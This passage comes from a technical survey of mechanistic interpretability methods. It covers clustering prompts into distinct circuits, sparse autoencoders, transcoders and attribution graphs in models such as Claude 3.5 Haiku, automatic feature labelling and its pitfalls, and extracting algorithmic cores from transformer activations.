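The toy case is small enough to skip steps 2 and 3. With $K=2$, k-means puts examples 1 to 3 in one group and examples 4 to 6 in the other. The first group has average scores of 0.9 for X and 0.1 for Y, and the second has the reverse. If each circuit keeps only its group's top edge, and a circuit's faithfulness on an example equals that edge's score, then each circuit's faithfulness averages 0.9 on its own group and 0.1 on the other.

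Some of this contrast would appear even with random groups. A random split, with examples 1, 2 and 4 in one group and 3, 5 and 6 in the other, also yields an X circuit and a Y circuit. Each scores 0.7 on its own group and 0.3 on the other. Rai and colleagues therefore compare their clusters with random groups of the same sizes.

DCD-Cluster separated mixtures of different tasks without access to the task labels. In all three models, every cluster contained examples of only one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for list continuation scored near zero on almost all the examples of indirect object identification, and vice versa. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks.

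The results within a single task were weaker. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, most examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant. The cluster circuits covered clearly different variants in four of those pairs and showed a fainter difference in a fifth. Random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups. Rai and colleagues call the clusters hypotheses about mechanistic differences and acknowledge that the method relies on the assumption that attribution scores reflect the model's mechanism.

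### Grouping without a task label

A person still chose the four tasks. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started from ordinary text instead. They conjecture that language models learn a set of discrete skills, which they call quanta, and they looked for these skills by clustering individual next-token predictions. For each prediction $i$, they computed the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the model's weights and compared predictions by

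$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}.$$

The gradients of two predictions should be large and similar in any part of the network that both depend on, and should barely overlap if the predictions depend on different parts. The method takes a lot of compute, so they used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside the embeddings, and 10,000 tokens that it predicted correctly and confidently.

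Many of the 400 resulting clusters were coherent. One grouped examples of continuing a numbered sequence, where the correct tokens differed but the rule was the same. In most clusters, however, all the examples had the same correct token. On inspection, these examples usually also shared the reason for predicting it. Still, the method is biased toward grouping examples by their correct token, because two predictions with the same correct token send similar error signals back into the network regardless of the preceding text.

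Clustering also puts each prediction in exactly one group, which assumes that each prediction uses only one skill. Michaud and colleagues think this assumption is probably unrealistic. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction. They also describe their method as neither very principled nor scalable.

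In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a nearly automatic pipeline. They clustered predictions from a large text corpus, using gradients or the activations of sparse autoencoder features, and then searched Pythia-70M for the circuit behind each cluster. The search needs no contrasting prompts because it ablates features to zero and measures the effect on the probability of the correct next token. The pipeline produced thousands of circuits for behaviours that nobody had specified, such as predicting commas in dates.

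The circuits also showed that a coherent cluster can involve more than one mechanism. The circuit for a cluster of incrementing sequences, which looked like a single skill, contained two kinds of feature. Some features handle succession in general, as in "Chapter 1, Chapter 2". Others detect that a particular word came before a 3 earlier in the text, and promote 3 or 4 when the word appears again. A second cluster, in which the model predicts "to" before a verb, also combined two separate mechanisms. Marks and colleagues describe evaluating such clusters as an important open problem.

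In both projects, the correct answer is whatever token came next in the text. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) instead let the model write its own answers in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*. For each of 300 ambiguous questions, they sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B and computed two vectors for each answer. One came from a separate embedding model and represented the answer's meaning. The other, an attribution vector, recorded how strongly features in the question pushed the model towards the words of that answer. These features came from transcoders, sparse models trained to imitate an MLP's computation. Answers with similar meanings sometimes had very different attribution vectors, and answers with different meanings sometimes had similar ones.

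Their method therefore groups answers by both meaning and attribution. They compared it with k-means on meaning alone and on attribution alone, using a similar effective number of clusters, and their method had the lowest combined error in 94% of settings. This result is modest, because the method's objective includes the combined error and each baseline uses only one of the two descriptions. As additional evidence, they steered the model along the features typical of a cluster.

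### What fixes the number of groups

Michaud and colleagues had no principled way to choose the number of clusters, so they tried many values. For their task mixtures, Rai and colleagues used the gap statistic, which compares the clusters' tightness with that of points scattered at random over the same region. They added clusters until the advantage over random points no longer clearly grew. On the GPT-2 mixture, which had two tasks with three variants each, this method gave 6, 7 or 12 clusters depending on the clustering algorithm.

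The gap statistic did worse on variants of a single task, where it typically chose 10 clusters for data that contained two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set $K$ to the true number of variants in those experiments, a number nobody would have in a real investigation. The method still received no labels showing which variant each example belonged to.

Cho and colleagues let the number emerge from a trade-off. Their method minimises

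$$\mathcal{L} = H(C) + \beta\left[\gamma D_{\mathrm{meaning}} + (1-\gamma) D_{\mathrm{attribution}}\right],$$

where $H(C)$ is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which grows as the clusters multiply, and each $D$ measures how far answers lie from the centre of their cluster. The weight $\gamma$ balances meaning against attribution. The algorithm starts with one cluster and splits it when the drop in error is worth more than the added entropy. For example, dividing a cluster that holds half the total probability into two equal parts adds $0.5 \ln 2 \approx 0.35$ to the entropy. With $\beta = 1$, the bracketed error must fall by more than 0.35 to justify the split, and with $\beta = 2$ it must fall by more than 0.17. A person still has to choose $\beta$, so the method replaces a choice of number with a choice of resolution.

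### Surface form or mechanism

Clusters can follow the wording of a prompt even when the mechanism doesn't change. In Llama, DCD-Cluster separated sums written in symbols from sums written in words without error, yet the circuit for each kind also worked on the other. The symbolic circuit scored 1.00 on verbal sums and 0.93 on symbolic sums, while the verbal circuit scored 0.97 and 0.90. The two circuits shared only 35% of their combined edges, a smaller share than in six of the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, so low overlap alone is weak evidence that two mechanisms differ.

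Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, make the same point with a controlled experiment. They gave five Pythia models a copying task and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. ACDC returned different circuits for rare and common tokens, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core of edges common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single range also gave different circuits. They call the effect phantom specialization and suggest that the search picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs.

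Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that their tests can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule, and their tests detected the difference in those models. They conclude that researchers should test each circuit on every condition before claiming separate mechanisms.

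Comparing edges can also miss real differences, because an edge can carry different information on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt by finding the directions in earlier components' outputs that make an attention head attend where it does. On indirect object identification, the prompts fell into clear clusters, and heads received different signals in different clusters. The clusters depended on the order of the two names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia. Name order also roughly divided the clusters Rai and colleagues found in GPT-2. When Franco and colleagues gave models the task in four languages, many of the same components took part each time, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

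## Searching with learned features and tracing their interactions

An edge between two heads can carry different signals on different prompts, so a circuit of heads and MLPs does not show what its edges carry. Some methods therefore first learn new units, called features, from the network's activations, then search for a circuit among them. Researchers do not specify in advance which features the training should find.

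### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{in}}h + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{out}}z + b_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is a direction in activation space, and $z_i$ sets how much of direction $i$ goes into the reconstruction. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M have 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. Training minimises the average over a large sample of text of

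$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose only the first feature is present in the earlier example of three features stored as arrows in a plane. The ReLU leaves activations of 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns the first arrow exactly. The loss is then only the penalty, which is 0.1 if $\lambda = 0.1$. But an activation of 0.95 gives a slightly lower loss, $0.05^2 + 0.095 = 0.0975$, so training favours activations that understate the feature. Barez and colleagues describe variants that avoid this shrinkage. One keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and another, JumpReLU, passes an activation through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold.

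An autoencoder describes an activation but doesn't explain how the network computed it. A transcoder has the same form, but it receives an MLP's input and has to predict the MLP's output:

$$\|h^{\mathrm{out}} - (W_{\mathrm{out}}z + b_{\mathrm{out}})\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{in}}h^{\mathrm{in}} + b_{\mathrm{in}}).$$

A transcoder's features can replace the MLP's nonlinear step, which makes it possible to calculate the direct effect of one feature on another. This doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders with autoencoders at three depths in both the image and text streams of an image generator. In all six cases, the transcoders matched or slightly beat autoencoders with the same number of active features.

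Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream $x^\ell$ at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output of layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for strongly active features.

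| Learned model | Receives | Reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation at one place | The same activation |
| Transcoder | One MLP's input | That MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | Every MLP's output, from features in the same and earlier layers |

The cross-layer version shortens circuits because one feature can replace a chain of near-copies. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. But training it takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, for a 2-billion-parameter model, and about 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model with a larger dictionary.

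### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues find circuits among autoencoder features by adapting the gradient methods already used for edges between heads and MLPs:

1. Rewrite each chosen activation $x$ as $\sum_i f_i(x)v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$, where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, and $\epsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder missed. Including $\epsilon$ keeps the model's computation unchanged.
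2. Run the model on a pair of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers".
3. Estimate the effect of giving each feature its value from the other input. As in EAP-IG, this is the change multiplied by an average slope, here over ten blends of the feature's own two values.
4. Keep the features and error terms whose average effect exceeds a threshold, then score the connections between them and apply a second threshold.

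For example, suppose a feature's activation falls from 2 to 0 between the two inputs, and the average slope is 0.3. The estimated effect is −0.6, so the feature stays in the circuit at a threshold of 0.1. A feature with the same change and a slope of 0.02 would drop out.

On subject-verb agreement, a feature circuit of about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. For Gemma-2-2B the figures were about 500 and 50,000. Two measurement choices make this comparison less decisive. An error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of an MLP's output. Arora and colleagues found much larger circuits there than inside the MLP, so some of the gap may come from where the neurons were measured.

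The circuits small enough to read explained much less. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has", Marks and colleagues studied a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia and one of 223 nodes in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of only 0.21. These figures exclude the first third of each network, where features respond to particular words that may not appear in the test sentences. Still, the circuits show the outline of an algorithm. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the intervening clause and carry information about the subject's number to that position.

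### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues trace how a model processes a single prompt by replacing its MLPs with features, which produces what they call a replacement model. In their 18-layer test model, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and averaged 88 active features per token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, an error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token.

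The 18-layer replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. These excluded prompts the original got wrong and easy ones where it was more than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from its own tasks. The figures are hard to compare because the prompts and models differ, but they show that a fidelity score needs checking on the task at hand.

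For a particular prompt, the method corrects the replacement model in two ways. It adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, and it reuses the attention patterns and normalisation factors that the original model computed. The corrected version reproduces every activation and output on that prompt exactly. With attention frozen, the heads only move and transform information linearly, so the effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

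$$A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them. The total input to $t$, before its threshold, is the sum of these effects. If one feature with activation 2 has a weight of 1.5 to the target, and another contributes −0.5, the target receives 2.5.

The attribution graph contains these effects as edges. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. The full graph can have millions of edges, so a pruning step ranks nodes by their influence on the output. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If $A$ now denotes the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

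$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose the output receives 60% of its input from a feature and 40% from an error term, and the feature receives half of its input from a token and half from another error term. The token's influence on the output is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. Ameisen and colleagues call the tokens' total influence the replacement score. Their completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In this example, the completeness score is $(0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.5)/1.6 = 0.56$.

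By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the trade-off between size and completeness was:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
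| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer or worked out the state first.

In the graph, the token "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital city. Both routes lead to features that raise the score of "Austin" in the output. The graph also contains a shortcut that skips Texas, so the route through Texas is only part of the explanation.

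The researchers then changed these features in the original model. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features that promote capital cities, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to the changes in the answer because their intervention technique guarantees some of the predicted changes among features.

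They chose this example because the method worked on it. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then covered only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Addition from lookup tables

Arithmetic features are easier to check because researchers can test them on every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel routes to add 36 and 59. Some features estimate the size of the sum, and others determine that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model still used the rough size but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, but this explanation predicts 92, so it isn't exact.

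The lookup features that pair a final 6 with a final 9 are necessary because of how a feature works. A feature takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a threshold. Let $p(x,y)$ be the input to a feature from the numbers $x$ and $y$, so that

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. So no single step can produce a feature that responds to every sum of 5 and nothing else.

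Ameisen and colleagues compare this with work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from waves in the number embeddings and found evidence of the Clock algorithm in language models. The two accounts overlap, since the last digit is a remainder modulo 10, but Ameisen and colleagues describe heuristics where Kantamneni and Tegmark describe rotations. Features such as "the answer starts with 95" don't fit the wave description. The transcoder isn't guaranteed to find the simplest account either, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that some of its less important features are artefacts of periodic representations.

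A program should also cover more than one prompt. The transcoder's weights between features are the same for every prompt, and most of the connections between features active in two-digit addition make sense. Across the whole dictionary, the connections are much harder to interpret because many large weights link features that are never active together.

### Tools and models in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for making attribution graphs for open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, hosts the graphs, along with replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders.

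Much of the newer work uses ordinary transcoders, one per layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced circuits in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. It limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, and computing a graph took a few seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest. Once the transcoders exist, computing a graph is therefore quick, and most of the effort goes into interpreting it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) generates graphs automatically for a model that handles images and text, but human experts derive the final circuit from them.

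### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without labels. To label one, a person usually looks at passages of text that activate it strongly and at the output tokens it promotes. Language models can do this for millions of features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score measured how well these predictions correlated with the real activations.

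*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses tests that need less compute. In one, a language model is given the label and predicts which passages activate the feature. In another, it predicts whether highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature. Suppose five of ten passages activate a feature. If the model correctly identifies four of them and wrongly selects one of the other five, its accuracy is 80%.

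A wrong label can pass this kind of test. Ameisen and colleagues at first took a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5", because of the text that followed it in the examples. Both labels fit 36 + 59, and both correctly predict that the feature is inactive on a passage about football. Only a case such as 37 + 58, which ends in 5 but doesn't add a 6 and a 9, would separate them. The score depends on whether the test includes such cases, and outside arithmetic it is often unclear what they would be.

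A search can begin without a hypothesis, but researchers interpret its results when they label the features. Sharkey and colleagues describe this step of reverse engineering as forming hypotheses about what the parts do. The label "Texas", for example, is a hypothesis about when a feature will be active and what suppressing it will do. Researchers also have to judge which features belong together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groups they needed, and they generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running interventions, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

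Imperfect feature labels can still be useful. Marks and colleagues studied a classifier trained to predict people's professions on data in which gender perfectly matched profession. A person picked out the features that seemed irrelevant to the task, and removing them made the classifier generalise better.

### What the graphs leave out

Error terms can hide the part of the computation that matters. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a garbled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream error terms from their circuits severely disrupted the model. Error terms do at least make the missing part visible and measurable, and larger dictionaries reduce it, though with diminishing returns.

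When attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model moved information from one position to another. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer "Sally", but not that the model found the name by attending to what followed the earlier "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter B but not how it identified B as the right option. Ameisen and colleagues suggest scoring pairs of features by how much they increase attention between two positions, although the number of pairs grows very quickly.

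Graphs also omit inactive features by default, though a feature can matter because it was suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Someone has to think of such a comparison, so the method still partly depends on the kind of hypothesis it was meant to avoid. A person also chooses the prompt and the output to explain, a limitation that Cho and colleagues raise about circuit analysis in general.

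### Whether the features belong to the network

The size of the dictionary affects which concepts it contains. A larger dictionary may usefully split one feature for "bank" into separate features for investment banks and river banks, but it may also produce many narrow features that are less helpful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A specific feature can also replace a general one on some inputs. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S stays inactive on "short" because a feature for that word also encodes its first letter. Grouping related features by hand partly fixes these problems, and newer autoencoders learn broad and narrow features together.

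The learned features also depend on the random starting point of training. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same data often share fewer than half their features. Common, clear features are more likely to recur than rare ones, and broad groups of features may be more stable than their individual members. It is therefore safer to treat a dictionary as one workable description of the activations than as a list of the network's true parts. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, Barez and colleagues recommend considering supervised methods such as probes.

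A transcoder may also produce the right output by a different method from the MLP it imitates. For instance, its Copenhagen features may look simple even if Copenhagen and Denmark features in the original model reinforce each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating it in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were fairly good one layer later but got much worse over many layers, and larger dictionaries made this slightly worse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, which is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's derivatives as well as its outputs. Another is to split the network's own weights instead of training an imitation.

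In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The features' automatic label scores were similar to those of features from trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still gives similar activations to repeated words, so an autoencoder can find features for particular words, which are easy to label. A good average score therefore doesn't establish that a dictionary has captured anything the network learned.

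This doesn't undermine the Dallas experiment, because a random network wouldn't produce the correct answer, Austin, that the intervention changed to Sacramento. But it means that label scores should be compared with those from a random network, and that a claim about a learned algorithm also needs evidence from interventions.

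## Finding low-dimensional subspaces and causal variables

A learned dictionary can contain millions of features even when a task uses only a few directions in activation space. In the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues, ten directions out of 512 encoded the answer. Subspace methods search for such directions without learning a dictionary first. Some are also meant to recover the variables that the directions encode and the rules that connect those variables.

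### Directions that vary and directions that matter

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, but the rest of the network may not use those directions. Suppose a layer has two independent coordinates, $x$ with a standard deviation of 10 and $y$ with a standard deviation of 1, and the output equals $y$. The first principal component is the $x$ axis, which accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%. Fixing $x$ at zero doesn't change the output, while fixing $y$ at zero removes only 1% of the variance but stops the output from responding to the input.

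Sensitivity alone is also a poor guide, because a direction matters only when it varies across inputs and the output responds to it. If the output were $y + 1000u$, it would be far more sensitive to $u$ than to $y$, but if $u$ were zero on every input, it would play no part in what the network computes.

Researchers who study recurrent networks had earlier used fixed-point analysis to find low-dimensional structure. A recurrent network applies the same function at every step, so with a constant input its state follows $h_{t+1} = F(h_t)$. The analysis finds states where $F(h^*) = h^*$ and approximates $F$ near each one with a linear map. The eigenvalues of that map show which directions fade, persist or rotate. If most directions fade quickly, the few that remain describe the network's long-run behaviour. The layers of a standard transformer each apply a different function, so the technique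 doesn't apply directly, but the eigenvalues of a fitted linear map are still useful.

### Extracting an algorithmic core

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for directions that are both active and relevant. An algorithmic core is a compact subspace that is necessary and sufficient for a task and recurs across independently trained models. The extraction has four steps:

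1. Run the network on $N$ inputs and collect one layer's activations, minus their average, in a matrix $H$ with one row per input.
2. Choose the outputs that define the task. For each input, calculate how fast those outputs change with each coordinate of the activation, and stack these slopes in a matrix $J$.
3. Factor the product by singular value decomposition, $HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$. Large singular values mark patterns that combine high activity with high relevance.
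4. Map the first $r$ columns of $U$ back into activation space, which gives the core $\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{span}(H^\top U_r)$.

In the two-coordinate example, every row of $J$ is $(0, 1)$. The product therefore ignores $x$, and the core is the $y$ axis.

Correlation between the coordinates can distort the result. If $x$ and $y$ have a correlation of 0.5, the same calculation gives the direction $(5, 1)$, which lies mostly along the idle coordinate. An output computed from that direction alone has a correlation of only about 0.5 with the original, so the extraction needs a separate test.

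Schiffman tests a core by ablation. If $P$ is the projection onto the core, replacing the activation $h$ with $Ph$ keeps only the core, and replacing it with $h - Ph$ removes the core. The core is sufficient if the network still performs the task with the core alone, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to about chance. These are properties of the whole subspace, so a core can pass both tests even if some of its dimensions are dispensable and the rest of the activation also carries information about the task.

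### Cores in two small transformers

Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers on sequences from a four-state Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. At each step the chain stays in its current state with probability 0.75 or moves to the next state with probability 0.25, so the best possible prediction is right 75% of the time.

The extraction found a three-dimensional core in each model's 64-dimensional activations. Accuracy was 74.8% with either the full activation or the core alone. Removing the core reduced accuracy to between 23.7% and 26.1%, where chance is 25%. The core has three dimensions, as expected, because four probabilities that add up to 1 have only three free values.

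To find out what the core computes, Schiffman fitted a linear map from its coordinates at one step to those at the next, $z_{t+1} \approx Az_t$. The eigenvalues of $A$ were $0.75 \pm 0.25i$ and a real value between 0.48 and 0.51, depending on the model. The chain's eigenvalues are $0.75 \pm 0.25i$ and 0.5. The complex pair describes a shrinking rotation, which corresponds to the chain cycling through its states while its starting point matters less and less.

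The cores lie in unrelated directions in the three models, but linear combinations of their coordinates match closely across models, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.999. Some of this agreement is not specific to the cores, since random three-dimensional subspaces gave correlations of 0.89 and 0.65 for the two best-matched combinations in a control with twelve models. Only the third combination clearly separated the two, with a correlation of 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.95 for the cores. Principal component analysis (PCA) found almost exactly the same core, so this task confirms that the extraction works but gives no reason to prefer it over PCA.

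The second case is addition modulo 53 in three two-layer transformers. Before grokking, the extracted subspaces were neither sufficient nor necessary. Compact cores appeared when the models began to generalise, at about epoch 800. Schiffman averaged the core's activations for each answer and fitted a linear map from each average to the average for the next answer. Before grokking, the map's eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle. At grokking they moved onto the circle, which means adding 1 rotates the representation without shrinking it.

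This matches the circles that researchers had found by hand, and nobody had to recognise a wave in the weights. Someone still had to group the activations by answer and decide to look for a map from each answer to the next, which assumes that the order of the answers matters.

When Schiffman continued training to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, which penalises large weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of dimensions needed to perform the task hardly changed, but more had to be removed to make the network fail, and the number of rotation frequencies approached the maximum of 26. The cores stayed compact when Schiffman turned weight decay off shortly after grokking.

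Schiffman explains this by redundancy. Suppose two frequencies are equally useful and the network needs a total strength of 1. Using only one gives a squared size of $1^2 = 1$, while splitting the strength equally between them gives $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Weight decay therefore favours spreading the same computation over every available frequency. The same theory predicts that stronger weight decay and a larger modulus make generalisation happen sooner, and experiments that varied each one fitted the prediction closely.

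A core's size therefore depends partly on how many copies of a computation the network contains. At epoch 2,000, the first 10 ranked dimensions were enough to perform the task, but 18 had to be removed before the network failed at it. Ranking the dimensions still helped, since the corresponding averages in random order were 44 and 49.

### A single axis for grammatical number

For subject-verb agreement, Schiffman used 1,200 prompts such as "The key to the cabinets" and measured the margin

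$$f = (\ell_{\mathrm{are}} + \ell_{\mathrm{were}}) - (\ell_{\mathrm{is}} + \ell_{\mathrm{was}}),$$

where each $\ell$ is a logit. In GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, the core was a single axis in a late layer. In addition to keeping or removing the axis, Schiffman flipped it by reflecting each activation to the other side of the average.

The table gives the probability that a plural prompt has a higher margin than a singular one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the preference is fully reversed.

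| What the model keeps | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.921 |
| Only the axis | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.975 |
| Everything except the axis | 0.241 | 0.217 | 0.244 |
| Everything, with the axis flipped | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern. Flipping the axis made GPT-2 Medium continue a famous sentence with "all men is created equal". It also changed other verbs, including "has" and "have", which suggests that the axis encodes grammatical number generally, rather than just a preference among the four verbs in the margin.

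The axis alone does better than the full model, so it leaves out whatever makes the model err. Removing the axis gives scores well below chance, so the rest of the activation favours the wrong verb. A plausible reason is that each prompt also contains a second noun of the opposite number to the subject, and without the subject's number the model may match the verb to "cabinets" instead of "key".

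The axis also points in nearly the same direction as the difference between the average plural and average singular activation, which is much simpler to calculate. Unlike that calculation, the extraction doesn't need a label for each prompt, but a person still wrote the singular and plural prompts and chose the verbs. Schiffman acknowledges that extracting a core from a model that does many things is hypothesis-driven.

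Indirect object identification was harder to confine to one token position. A seven-dimensional core at the last token of GPT-2 Small was enough for the task, and flipping it reversed the answer, but removing it left the score at 0.95. Schiffman then looked for a pair of cores, one at the repeated name and one at the last token. The smallest pair that passed every test had 16 dimensions in GPT-2 Small and 143 in Gemma-2. On new prompts, removing both cores left scores between 0.53 and 0.69 across six models, so the cores were only approximately necessary in some of them.

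When Schiffman swapped the contents of the first core, a linear map from the first core to the second predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change in the second. The map is closer to a program than a list of directions is, because it describes how one variable affects another.

### Partitioning activation space without a task

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) presents neighbour distance minimisation, which divides the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces without needing a task or an output measure. The method assumes that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a". Such features can share a few dimensions, while features that often occur together interfere less if they are orthogonal. A group of mutually exclusive features would then occupy its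 own subspace and act like a variable that takes one value at a time.

The method learns a rotation $R$, possibly with a reflection, and cuts the rotated activation $\hat h_n = Rh_n$ into blocks of coordinates. For each block $s$ and activation $n$, it finds the nearest other activation $n^*$ within that block, then adjusts the rotation to bring such neighbours closer:

$$\min_R \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\|\hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\right\| \quad \text{subject to } R^\top R = I.$$

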